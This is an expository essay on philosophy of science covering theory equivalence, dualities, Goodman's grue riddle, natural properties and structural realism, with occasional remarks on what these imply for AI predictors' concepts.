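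Norton accepts that nobody has to treat such theories as one, and Lorentz never did. Norton objects to inferring from a few examples that every theory has an equivalent rival. In *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, Magnus and Frost-Arnold (2010) use "identical rivals response" for the reply that the supposed rivals are really one theory. Physicists sometimes make this reply. They argued for years over how temperature changes between moving observers in special relativity, and eventually decided that the competing rules did not differ about anything physical.

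The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* objects that there may not always be a formulation without the surplus. In Lorentz's theory, for example, removing only the ether's state of rest leaves Maxwell's equations with no frame to hold in. Norton's argument also covers only pairs of theories that somebody can prove equivalent. Two theories might agree on every observation but have too little in common for anyone to find a proof. Two large neural networks could easily be in that position, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to work in similar ways.

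### Defining one theory's terms in the other's

Quine imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout modern science. The new textbooks would contradict the old ones, but nobody would count them as a rival theory. He proposed that two formulations express the same theory if reinterpreting the predicates of one turns it into the other. Magnus argues in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals* that this test gives the wrong answer in some important cases.

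Clark Glymour brought a related test from logic into the philosophy of science. Two theories are *definitionally equivalent* if each can define the other's terms in such a way that, once one adds the definitions, both have the same theorems. Consider a theory of order that uses only "less than" and has two axioms:

- Nothing is less than itself.
- If $x < y$ and $y < z$, then $x < z$.

Another theory uses only "less than or equal to":

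- $x \le x$ for everything.
- If $x \le y$ and $y \le x$, then $x = y$.
- If $x \le y$ and $y \le z$, then $x \le z$.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the relation $<$ holds for three ordered pairs and $\le$ holds for six, so the theories list different facts. But each can define the other's relation:

$$x \le y \;\text{ means }\; (x < y \text{ or } x = y), \qquad x < y \;\text{ means }\; (x \le y \text{ and } x \ne y)$$

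With these definitions, each theory's axioms follow from the other's. For example, suppose $x \le y$ and $y \le x$ but $x \ne y$. Then $x < y$ and $y < x$, so $x < x$, which the first theory forbids. Therefore $x = y$, as the second theory requires.

The definitions must also undo each other. If we define $\le$ from $<$ and then define "less than" from $\le$, we get "($x < y$ or $x = y$) and $x \ne y$", which is equivalent to $x < y$. Glymour's own example of gorce and morce fails this test because the translation works in only one direction. If the theories are about the physical world, the translation must preserve their predictions as well as their theorems.

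### Weaker tests

Many philosophers of physics find definitional equivalence too strict. One can state plane geometry using only points, with a basic relation that holds when three points lie on a line, or using only lines, with a basic relation that holds when three lines meet at a point. The usual axiom about parallels mentions both points and lines. It is that through any point off a given line runs another line that never meets it. Stated using only points, the axiom is that for any three points $p$, $q$ and $r$ that are not in line, there is a further point $s$ such that no point in line with $p$ and $s$ is also in line with $q$ and $r$.

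Both versions are ordinary geometry, but Barrett points out in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* that they are not definitionally equivalent. For example, a plane can have just four points and six lines, one for each pair of points. A definition can introduce a new relation among the four points, but it cannot increase the number of objects from four to six.

*Morita equivalence* removes this obstacle by letting us define new kinds of object from a theory's existing ones. A line becomes a pair of points, and pairs that lie along the same line count as one. Four points form six pairs, which give the six lines. Going the other way, a point becomes a pair of lines that meet, with all pairs that meet at the same point counted as one. Of the fifteen pairs of lines, three are parallel and twelve meet. Three lines pass through each point, so three of the twelve pairs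 meet at each point, which gives the original four points.

*Categorical equivalence* is weaker still, and it has the advantage that physicists do not need to write their theories in formal logic to use it. A *model* of a theory is a complete situation that the theory allows. A theory's models form a *category* when one includes the maps between them that preserve their structure. Two theories are categorically equivalent if some translation from one to the other meets these conditions:

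- Every model of the second theory has the same structure as the translation of some model of the first.
- The maps between any two models of the first theory match, one for one, the maps between their translations.
- The translation preserves the predictions.

The condition on maps is meant to detect surplus. In the modern formulation of Newton's mechanics, a map connects a solar system at rest with the same system drifting at 100 kilometres a second, because they are the same situation. If absolute velocity is real, they are different situations, so no map connects them.

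A test can also be much too strict. All observers agree on a certain combination of time and distance, which some physicists write as $c^2t^2 - x^2$ and others as $x^2 - c^2t^2$. Barrett shows that if equivalent theories must have models with exactly the same structure, this choice of sign produces two different theories of general relativity. Categorical equivalence correctly counts them as one theory.

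### Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics

Textbooks usually present Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics as two forms of the same theory. In the Lagrangian form, a system's state is its position $x$ and velocity $v$, and a function $L$ determines how it moves. In the Hamiltonian form, the state is position and momentum $p$, and the function is $H$, usually the total energy. For the harmonic oscillator,

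$$L = \frac{1}{2}mv^2 - \frac{1}{2}m\omega^2x^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \frac{1}{2}m\omega^2x^2$$

The laws of motion are

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \quad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}$$

For a harmonic oscillator, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics both give a force of $-m\omega^2x$ and the same oscillation. The Lagrangian form converts to the Hamiltonian form through the definitions $p = \partial L/\partial v$, which here is $mv$, and $H = pv - L$.

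Barrett finds that whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are equivalent depends on which features one regards as essential. Suppose the essential features of Lagrangian mechanics are $L$ and the division of the state into position and velocity, and those of Hamiltonian mechanics are $H$ and the division into position and momentum. Then the theories are categorically equivalent, provided that one can convert velocities smoothly into momenta and back. He conjectures that the equivalence fails for systems where this conversion is impossible.

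But physicists often state Hamiltonian mechanics more abstractly, on a space of states that need not divide into positions and momenta. Lagrangian mechanics is not equivalent to this version. This result captures the philosopher Jill North's 2009 claim that Hamiltonian mechanics has less structure than Lagrangian mechanics. In *Formulations of Classical Mechanics* (2019), North suggests that the mathematical and metaphysical differences may be large enough to make the two distinct theories.

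The equivalence also fails if one counts only the laws of motion as essential and ignores the exact values of $L$ and $H$. To see how, double the oscillator's $L$. Both sides of the Lagrangian law double, so a body with a given position and velocity moves exactly as before. But the momentum is now $2mv$, and the Hamiltonian becomes

$$H' = \frac{p^2}{4m} + m\omega^2x^2$$

A state with a given $x$ and $p$ now has velocity $p/2m$ instead of $p/m$. Two descriptions with the same law of motion in Lagrangian form therefore have different laws in Hamiltonian form. Barrett connects this kind of mismatch with Curiel's (2011) *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, which argues that the Lagrangian framework is the natural one for classical systems. Velocity is always the rate of change of position, but the relation between momentum and velocity depends on $H$.

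Barrett's results make the disagreement precise but cannot settle it, because North, Curiel and the textbooks differ on which features are essential. Everyone involved can still convert one formulation into the other. A predictor that stored an oscillator's momentum could report its velocity just by dividing by its mass.

### Dualities

Two theories are *dual* if a systematic map pairs the solutions of one with empirically equivalent solutions of the other. The most striking examples come from string theory, an experimentally unconfirmed theory whose basic objects include tiny strings. It has five versions, and Le Bihan and Read's *Duality and Ontology* describes a web of dualities that connects them.

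In *T-duality*, one dimension of space is a circle of radius $R$. A string can travel around the circle, and it can also wrap around it like a rubber band. In suitable units, a string with $n$ units of momentum that wraps around $w$ times has an energy whose square includes

$$\left(\frac{n}{R}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{wR}{\alpha'}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha'$ is a constant that sets the typical length of a string. Replacing $R$ by $\alpha'/R$ and exchanging $n$ with $w$ swaps the two terms and leaves the sum as it was. A world with a large circle and a world with a small one therefore have the same energies.

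The *AdS/CFT correspondence* connects theories that differ even more. One is a string theory, which includes gravity, in a particular kind of curved spacetime. The other is a field theory in a spacetime with fewer dimensions. Taken literally, the theories imply different numbers of dimensions, and physicists were surprised to find any connection between them.

Physicists have not proved that the field theory and the string theory are fully equivalent, because they have an exact formulation of the field theory but only an approximate one of the string theory. This apparent counterexample therefore doesn't refute Norton, who expects provably equivalent theories to have similar structures. Where physicists can follow a duality in detail, as with the circle, they match the quantities of one theory with those of the other, as Norton would predict.

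Dawid and Franzmann (2025), in *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A *qubit* is a quantum system with two basic states. Write $\sigma^z$ and $\sigma^x$ for two quantities that one can measure on a qubit, each with possible values $+1$ and $-1$. Suppose that two qubits have the energy

$$H = J\sigma_1^z\sigma_2^z + h(\sigma_1^x + \sigma_2^x)$$

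They interact with strength $J$, and each sits in a magnetic field of strength $h$. Now define

$$\mu_1^z = \sigma_1^x, \quad \mu_2^z = \sigma_1^x\sigma_2^x, \quad \mu_1^x = \sigma_1^z\sigma_2^z, \quad \mu_2^x = \sigma_2^z$$

The new quantities obey the same algebra as the old ones, so they also describe two qubits. Because $(\sigma_1^x)^2 = 1$, the product $\mu_1^z\mu_2^z$ equals $\sigma_2^x$, and the energy becomes

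$$H = J\mu_1^x + h\mu_1^z + h\mu_1^z\mu_2^z$$

Now $J$ is the strength of a field that acts on one qubit, and $h$ is the strength of both the interaction and another field. Both descriptions have the same possible energies, $\pm J$ and $\pm\sqrt{J^2 + 4h^2}$, but they divide the system into different parts.

Many philosophers respond to dualities by believing only in the *common core*, the structure that dual theories share. For the versions of Newton's theory with different absolute velocities, the common core is the modern formulation. Le Bihan and Read point out that identifying a core does not end the underdetermination, because it adds another candidate without ruling out the originals. Ruling those out requires a further principle, such as Leibniz's claim that no two possible worlds differ only in undetectable ways, and Le Bihan and Read see no independent reason to accept one. They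 also note that physicists often hope instead for a deeper theory that contains all the dual theories as special cases. Quantum mechanics after von Neumann was such a theory for matrix and wave mechanics.

Dawid and Franzmann think it is a mistake to look for one ontology behind dual theories. They would believe in the theory's full formal structure, but they think which objects exist depends on the conditions under which observers can access the world. In their example, experimenters whose equipment acts on one $\sigma$ qubit at a time would have good reason to treat those qubits as the objects. This is a sensible account of how physicists talk, but it gives up an ontology independent of observers, which is what many realists wanted from a theory.

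### Equivalent theories with different objects

A geometry based on points and one based on lines share no basic objects, which makes them a hard case for anyone who wants a common core. LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, treats them as theories of spacetime and derives a contradiction. Equivalent theories should have the same ontology. But by a method that goes back to Quine, a theory's ontology consists of exactly the kinds of thing whose existence its sentences assert, so one theory is committed to points but not lines, and the other to the reverse. These claims conflict if the two theories are equivalent, and LeBrun resolves the conflict by rejecting Quine's method.

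He considers two ways of saving it. One is to hold that both theories concern the same things under different names. But philosophers who use Quine's method also rely on paraphrase, for example replacing "there is a hole in the cheese" with "there is a perforation in the cheese" to avoid believing in holes. If equivalent theories always concern the same things, such a paraphrase doesn't avoid that belief. The other way is to treat the theories as equivalent in information but prefer one as the better picture of reality, as North does. LeBrun objects that philosophers would then be choosing between the theories without any scientific grounds.

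His argument depends on accepting a test at least as permissive as Morita equivalence, so he adds an electrical network for readers who want a stricter test. One theory assigns a potential to each junction, and the other assigns a potential difference to each wire. If three connected junctions are at 0, 5 and 12 volts, the differences along the wires are 5, 7 and 12. But adding 100 volts to every junction doesn't change those differences, so they determine the potentials only after someone chooses a reference junction. The network is therefore more like absolute velocity than like the two theories of order, and the geometrical example is better.

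If LeBrun is right about geometry, one predictor could represent space with points and another with lines without disagreeing about what exists. Their basic concepts would be entirely different, but each could construct the other's exactly.

### How common are real rivals?

One can always find a rival theory that fits the data so far. The philosopher John Worrall stresses that sharing every observable consequence is a much stronger condition, and that rivals which meet it must also agree on many theoretical claims. By Quine's test, such rivals count as different theories only if no reinterpretation of their predicates turns one into the other, and few known pairs clearly meet both conditions.

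Some philosophers have therefore looked for a general method of constructing rivals. André Kukla suggested that for any theory *T*, one can construct a rival by claiming that *T* is false but everything observable is as *T* implies. Norton answers that anyone who does this uses *T* to work out the predictions and then denies *T* for no reason. He compares it to the claim that the world began in 4004 BC with all its fossils in place. Someone who believes this can work out which fossils to expect only by using ordinary geology. Norton considers the fossils strong evidence for an ancient earth and no evidence for a recent creation.

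Probability theory supports his verdict but not quite his reason. For rival theories $A$ and $B$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both theories imply the evidence, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Finding a fossil therefore doesn't favor an ancient earth over a recent creation with exactly those fossils. The creation theory is improbable because it starts with a very low probability, since a recent creation could have come with any fossils or none. When two theories make the same predictions, the choice between them depends entirely on prior assumptions, which for a machine are its inductive bias.

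Laudan and Leplin object that changes in instruments and auxiliary assumptions can let us distinguish theories that once looked equivalent. Their objection applies to less contrived rivals. They accept that particular theories may have lasting equivalents, but want this shown case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reply that a theory might always have some equivalent rival, even if no single rival lasts. That would be a problem, but examples like absolute velocity give little reason to expect that new rivals will keep appearing.

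The philosopher John Earman gave a more serious example in 1993. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that an observer could not tell apart even by living forever. Norton notes that the observations of all observers together would determine the shape, although nobody could collect them in one place. Quine's definition counts observations at places nobody can reach, so under it these universes are not empirically equivalent.

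Stanford's worry about theories that nobody has yet thought of applies even if no two theories are permanently equivalent. His evidence includes the sequence of theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present. Each case of underdetermination in that sequence was temporary, but there was always another. Philip Kitcher responded to talk of possible rivals with "give us a rival explanation", and promised to consider it once he had it. That is a fair reply to Kukla's recipe but a weak one to Stanford, whose point is that earlier scientists could not have produced the rivals that eventually replaced their theories. Stanford admits that history is only fallible evidence that the pattern will continue.

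His examples also differ the most in their concepts. Aristotle explained falling bodies by their natural places and Newton by forces, and neither set of terms can be defined using the other. But those theories make different predictions, so further evidence could decide between them. Most of the pairs that no evidence could decide between are similar enough that a short translation turns one theory into the other. The argument from precedent would be much stronger with a pair that no evidence could decide between and whose concepts were very different. The best candidates are string dualities that physicists have not yet proved.

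## Goodman's grue and the choice of predicates

To change a theory's concepts without changing its predictions, one only has to define new predicates (words for properties) from the old ones and restate the theory using them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman did this with "green" and "blue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and raised a problem about how anyone learns from experience.

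Goodman picked a future time *t* and defined two predicates:

- A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green.

All emeralds could be grue without any stone changing colour. The ones examined before *t* would be green, and the rest would have been blue all along. People often retell the example as a story about stones that turn from green to blue at *t*. Timothy Chow, who has collected Goodman's wordings from different editions, quotes a later remark in which Goodman calls this a misunderstanding.

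### A thousand emeralds

Suppose *t* is the start of 2030, and before then jewellers examine 1,000 emeralds and find that all are green. Each emerald is also grue, because it is green and jewellers examined it before *t*. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

On 2 January 2030 a jeweller examines stone 1,001. It will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue.

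A standard formula for learning from repetition gets into trouble here. According to Laplace's rule of succession, if a result has occurred in all of $n$ trials, the probability that it will occur in the next one is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} = \frac{1001}{1002} \approx 0.999$$

The rule gives a probability of 0.999 that stone 1,001 is green if we apply it to "green", and 0.999 that the stone is grue, and therefore blue, if we apply it to "grue". The stone can't be both green and blue, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.998. The rule works only if somebody first decides which predicates to use it on.

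A *projectible* predicate is one whose observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" does not, and Goodman's *new riddle of induction* is the problem of explaining why. David Hume's older problem was whether past regularities justify any predictions at all. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that finding a fault in the word "grue" would not solve Goodman's riddle. A solution has to explain why scientists treat some models as legitimate and ignore others that the data support equally well.

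The familiar continuation is not always the right one, either. Slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society give an example from chemistry. A sample is "inertactive" if someone tests it before 23 March 1962 and it fails to react, or tests it later and it reacts. Every sample of xenon tested before that date was both inert and inertactive. At about seven in the evening on 23 March, Neil Bartlett made xenon react with platinum hexafluoride. Chemists attribute the reaction to the platinum compound, not the date, since earlier samples would presumably have reacted with it too.

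### Why the date does not settle the matter

The obvious complaint about "grue" is that its definition mentions a time and the meaning of "green" does not. Goodman's reply uses a symmetry between the two pairs of words. For any green or blue stone, let $g$ be 0 if the stone is green and 1 if it is blue. Let $s$ be 0 if someone examines it before *t* and 1 otherwise. Let $q$ be 0 if it is grue and 1 if it is bleen. Then

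$$q = g + s \pmod 2, \qquad g = q + s \pmod 2$$

where "mod 2" means that 1 + 1 counts as 0. For example, a green stone that nobody examines before *t* has $g = 0$ and $s = 1$, so $q = 1$ and the stone is bleen. The two formulas are the same except that $g$ and $q$ have changed places.

A speaker raised on "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" the strange, time-dependent word. They would have to define a green thing as one that is either grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*. Banning predicates that mention dates would not help much, because one can build similar predicates without them, such as "green and lighter than a kilogram, or blue and heavier".

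Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the definitions of green and grue are symmetric but that other facts can break the symmetry. Gems of one type generally share the same physical properties, including colour, but they do not share properties like grue in this way. One can add that a person shown a stone in a room without a calendar can tell whether it is green but not whether it is grue.

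A defender of the riddle can restate these facts in grue-like terms too, and eventually restate the whole of science. Norton answers that the two complete descriptions would then probably be notational variants. His illustration is a night in which every length and every duration doubles and every mass halves. The speed of light keeps its value, because it is a length divided by a time. So does Planck's constant, which has the dimensions of mass times length squared divided by time:

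$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 \div 2 = 1$$

In Norton's example, everything expands, and an emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz now reflects infrared light at 275. Clocks, prisms and eyes change to match, so the stone looks the same and instruments still read 550. Norton leaves out gravity, which would make the change detectable. He thinks that "everything expanded" and "nothing expanded" describe the same world in different units.

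This is a good answer to the claim that no account of induction could favour green over grue, but it doesn't explain how a learner comes to favour green. People learned by examining gems, all of them before *t*, that gems of a type share a colour. Norton accepts that this knowledge rests on further inductions. He regards justifying them as Hume's problem of induction, in which grue plays no special part.

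### Different predictions and different vocabulary

The grue *hypothesis* makes different predictions from the green hypothesis, so the underdetermination is temporary and ends when someone looks at stone 1,001. If the stone is green, a sceptic can define a new predicate with a later *t*, but a hypothesis that uses it can be tested too.

A person can use the grue *vocabulary*, however, and still expect green emeralds. If one forecaster predicts that stone 1,001 will be green, and another, raised on "grue" and "bleen", predicts that it will be bleen, they expect the same stone. They can agree in this way about every stone anyone ever examines, since each can state all of the other's forecasts by adding $s$. Their predictive success therefore would not show which vocabulary each one uses.

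Discussions of grue often blur this distinction, perhaps because vocabulary tends to influence predictions. If a program stores $g$ for each stone and has an inductive bias toward the stored value staying the same, it will predict green after *t*, whereas a program with the same bias that stores $q$ will predict blue. But a program that stores $q$ could instead learn to predict a switch at *t*, and then its predictions would match the first program's exactly.

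The vocabulary is the more useful half of Goodman's example as a precedent for AI. Two predictors can agree on everything and still have different basic concepts, as with the geometries of points and of lines. The difference is easy to bridge, because "green" and "grue" are definitionally equivalent for anyone who can also say whether a stone was examined before *t*. Whether learners would really end up with such different vocabularies depends on why people prefer "green".

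### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer was to prefer the hypothesis with the better *entrenched* predicate when two equally supported hypotheses conflict. A predicate is entrenched if people have often used it in generalisations and applied those generalisations to new cases. "Green" has a long record of such use, while "grue" has almost none. New scientific terms can inherit some entrenchment from related older terms, so the rule does not forbid all new vocabulary. Dorst (2014) remarks in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to this solution.

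Goodman's appeal to past use is plausible as a description of what people do. But it can't favor "green" for its predictive success, because every correct forecast of a green emerald before *t* would have been just as correct with "grue" in place of "green". It can only count how often each predicate has been used, which is a weak guide. By 1961 chemists had often called xenon "inert" and never "inertactive", yet "inert" still misled them. Goodman could fairly reply that no rule of induction guarantees true conclusions, and that he wanted to say which inferences count as good ones.

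If entrenchment determines which predicates we should project, a community that had always spoken of grue and bleen would be right to expect blue emeralds after *t*. Entrenchment is a fact about human history, and a learner with a different history has no reason to favor the same predicates. A language model trained on human writing absorbs much of that history, but a network trained only on sensor readings would not.

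### Evolved similarity and natural kinds

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) traced the preference back beyond language, connecting the grue puzzle to an "innate flair" that people have for *natural kinds*, groups such as gold or ravens whose members are alike in ways that support generalisations. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes the sense of similarity as part of our animal inheritance, presumably produced by natural selection to the extent that it led to successful expectations. It changes as a person grows up, and science eventually replaces it with its own standards. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects grue to features that neural networks detect and humans do not. It also applies the same idea to colour, and says that green things look alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors.

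This explanation has a gap. All our ancestors lived before *t*, and every green thing they examined was also grue. An animal that sorted leaves by grueness would have eaten the same leaves and left as many descendants, so usefulness alone cannot explain why we sort things by green rather than grue. The mechanism of vision might explain it, since an eye that responds to wavelength is easier to build than one that also keeps track of the date. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about simplicity.

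Evolved similarity also differs between species. Honeybees see ultraviolet light and can hardly see red, so a flower that looks plain yellow to a person may have strong markings to a bee. Both can find the flower, but they sort flowers somewhat differently. We have even less reason to expect a machine with different sensors and no evolutionary past to share our sense of similarity.

Scientific kinds may be less particular to humans than the kinds we are born recognizing. *Natural kind* quotes an argument that it would be "utterly miraculous" for scientific categories to give such accurate predictions if they did not correspond, at least roughly, to real kinds in nature. If they do correspond, any successful learner should tend towards the same kinds. The argument gives some reason to doubt purely arbitrary categories. But past accuracy cannot rule out a category that differs from ours only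 after *t*, and reality may contain more than one good set of kinds. For most purposes, a chemist treats all chlorine atoms as one kind, while a nuclear physicist separates them by their number of neutrons.

*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a file in an archive from Stanford's AI laboratory, lists Quine's question among the philosophical problems that AI researchers must evade rather than solve. An engineer can evade it by building a measure of similarity into a system. The system's generalisations then depend on the measure the engineer chose.

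### Simplicity and the language that measures it

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If simplicity is measured by length, which hypothesis is simplest depends on the language, because any word the language lacks has to be defined using words it has. "All emeralds are green" is shorter than the grue hypothesis in English, but longer in a language whose only colour words are "grue" and "bleen".

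Giving the measurement to a computer does not remove the difficulty. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a hypothesis loses half its prior probability for every extra bit that it takes to write as a program. Suppose that in one programming language the grue hypothesis is 20 bits longer than its rival. The odds in favour of green are then

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ to } 1$$

and the 1,000 emeralds leave them there. In a language with grue and bleen built in, the odds could be the same in the other direction. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) defends Solomonoff's theory but includes grue among the problems that need further work, because making grue and bleen basic predicates turns the less plausible hypothesis into the simpler one.

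*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares the grue speaker's position to programming in a language that has no multiplication, only the function

$$F(x,y) = 17x - y - x^2 + 2xy$$

A programmer who can also add, subtract and halve can recover multiplication from this:

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(x,y) + F(x,x) - 33x + y\right]$$

For 3 and 4, the bracket is $62 + 57 - 99 + 4 = 24$, and half of that is 12. The language is awkward, but its programs can do everything that ordinary programs can. The awkwardness is limited, because a programmer can write the definition once and then refer to it. The 2011 work concedes that complexity theory does not solve Goodman's riddle, and focuses on how fast descriptions grow as problems get larger, to which a fixed change of vocabulary makes little difference.

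Learners with different built-in languages can start with opposite expectations about stone 1,001, but a single green stone after *t* refutes the grue hypothesis, however short its description was. With enough further evidence, the learners' forecasts should converge, but only in the long run. *Law without law* (2017) discusses a theorem about shortest descriptions, which implies that a computable regularity that has held for long enough will very probably continue. The theorem applies both to an ordinary regularity and to a grue-like one that reverses after some very large number of observations. These cases are consistent because "long enough" can be longer for the grue-like regularity, but the theorem doesn't help someone who has to bet before the reversal. Even learners whose forecasts have converged may still use different predicates to make them.

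### Lewis's natural properties

Measuring simplicity would be less arbitrary if there were one right language to measure it in. The philosopher David Lewis's theory of properties could supply that language. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts every class of actual and possible things as a property, however miscellaneous. The thousand emeralds alone form $2^{1000}$ classes. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, whether they are perfect duplicates or completely unlike, so sharing a property doesn't show that they are alike.

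Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of *natural properties*. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. He took the distinction to be objective and preferred to treat it as a matter of degree. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, illustrate it with negative charge, which Lewis would call far more natural than the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. They also report that some philosophers have taken up the idea eagerly, while others think it a disaster for metaphysics.

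Grueness does badly by this standard. A green emerald examined in 2020 and a blue sapphire first examined in 2031 are both grue, but they reflect different light. Goodman's symmetry between definitions makes no difference, since naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's words or history. If green is more natural than grue, it is so for people, bees and machines alike, and a community that projected grue would be mistaken by a standard that also applies to us. Philosophers have used the same idea to answer Newman's objection to structural realism, the view that science reveals only the structure of the unobservable world.

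It is unclear whether Lewis would have given Goodman this answer. *Naturalness and Projectibility* points out that Lewis never listed solving the riddle among the many uses of natural properties, and suggests that he may have either thought the solution too obvious to mention or doubted that it worked.

In practice, learners do not know which properties are natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis expected physics to identify the perfectly natural ones, so nobody can hope to list them until physicists have a final theory. Green will probably not be among them, since Lewis thought it unlikely that colours were genuine universals. Pruss (2021) concludes that in reasoning from evidence we should begin with the properties that are natural *for us*, meaning those we can observe directly. By that standard, green is much more natural than grue.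 This advice is sensible, but it makes naturalness depend on the learner, which Lewis's theory was supposed to avoid. A learner with an infrared camera, for example, can directly observe different properties from the ones we can.

Even if naturalness is the same for everyone, it only determines which properties a learner *should* project. The conclusion that a successful AI predictor *will* use natural properties requires the further claim that using them improves prediction on the data it receives. That claim is false for emeralds observed before *t*, because grue predicts them exactly as well as green does. It is more plausible for varied data, given the connection Lewis made between natural properties and causes. The light that a stone reflects affects how the stone looks through a coloured filter and what a light meter records, while its grueness has no separate effect on either. A predictor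 that stored grueness would have to work out the colour each time. Storing the colour would avoid that step, though this doesn't guarantee that the predictor will store it.

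## Structural realism and Newman's objection

Two people who disagree about which predicates are basic may still agree about how things are related. *Structural realism* is the view that we can learn from successful science the structure of the unobservable world, but not the nature of what has that structure. If this is right, predictive success does settle something about what exists, namely its structure, and theories with very different ontologies could both be correct about that structure.

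The philosopher John Worrall revived structural realism in 1989 because he found two opposing arguments persuasive. Realists argue that it would take a miracle for theories to predict so well if they were badly wrong about unobservable things. Their critics reply that successful theories have repeatedly been wrong in this way, since scientists later rejected many of the things those theories relied on. Worrall answered that the structure of those theories had survived.

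### Fresnel and Maxwell on reflected light

In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a piece of glass reflects. He thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether, which was denser inside the glass. Suppose that a ray meets the surface at an angle $i$ from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at an angle $r$. Write $I$, $R$ and $X$ for the sizes of the incoming, reflected and transmitted vibrations, and take the case in which the ether vibrates parallel to the surface. The ether on the two sides has to move together, so

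$$I + R = X$$

The energy that arrives must also leave, which in modern notation requires

$$(I^2 - R^2)\cot i = X^2 \cot r$$

(The energy in a beam depends on its width, its speed and the density of the ether, and for Fresnel's ether these combine to give the cotangents.) Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$(I - R)\cot i = X\cot r$$

and solving this together with the first equation gives

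$$\frac{R}{I} = -\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}$$

When light meets ordinary glass at 60 degrees, $r$ is about 35 degrees and the ratio is about −0.42. Energy is proportional to the square of the vibration's amplitude, so the glass reflects about 18 percent of this light.

In Maxwell's theory, light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields, and $I$, $R$ and $X$ are the strengths of the electric fields. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives $I + R = X$ again. The same requirement for the magnetic field gives $(I - R)\cot i = X\cot r$. The formula for reflected light is therefore exactly Fresnel's, although the derivation involves no elastic solid. Maxwell still believed in some kind of ether, but later physicists kept his equations and dropped the ether.

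Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates but right about the structure of light. He admitted that the example was unusually neat, since old equations more often survive only as approximations, as Newton's do in relativity. The philosopher Stathis Psillos objected that physicists had kept more than equations. They still believed, for example, that light carries energy and vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. It is hard to say whether those are facts about light's structure or its nature.

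Worrall's version of structural realism is *epistemic*. According to it, we can know only the structure of the unobservable world, but the things that have this structure may also have a nature we can't discover. In 1998, James Ladyman distinguished this from an *ontic* version, according to which structure is all there is.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell defended an epistemic version of structural realism in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He thought that we are directly acquainted only with our perceptions, and that we can infer from them how their external causes are arranged. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote his conclusion that "it is only structure that we can validly infer".

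Two relations have the same structure if we can pair off the things they relate so that the first relation holds between two things exactly when the second holds between their partners. Four runners ordered by finishing place have the same structure as four books ordered by thickness.

The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman replied to Russell in 1928. Suppose all we know about the outside world is that some relation between its objects has a structure *W*. Newman pointed out that some relation with this structure exists among any objects whatever, as long as there are as many of them as *W* requires.

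Take a teapot, the moon, a herring and the Eiffel Tower, and consider the claim that some relation orders these four things in a line. In mathematics, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Using initials, one such set is

$$\{(t,m),\ (t,h),\ (t,e),\ (m,h),\ (m,e),\ (h,e)\}$$

This relation puts the teapot first, then the moon, the herring and the tower. The set exists whatever the four things are like, so the claim is true of them and of any other four things. There are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ relations on four things, and 24 of them put the things in a line. The claim would be false only if the number of things were not four. By contrast, the claim that "heavier than" puts the four things in a line would be false if two of them weighed the same.

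Newman showed that a relation with the required structure can be more than a list of pairs, in case someone objects that a list is not a real relation. In his own example of four objects, the first is related to each of the other three, but those three are not related to each other. If we label the first object with a Latin letter and the others with Greek letters, the relation "has a label from a different alphabet" has exactly this structure. Anyone who can label the objects can do the same for any other structure.

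Russell also could not answer that science is about the *important* relations. He held that we know only the structure of relations in the outside world, so he had no way to pick out the important one from all those with the same structure. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable quality of the world.

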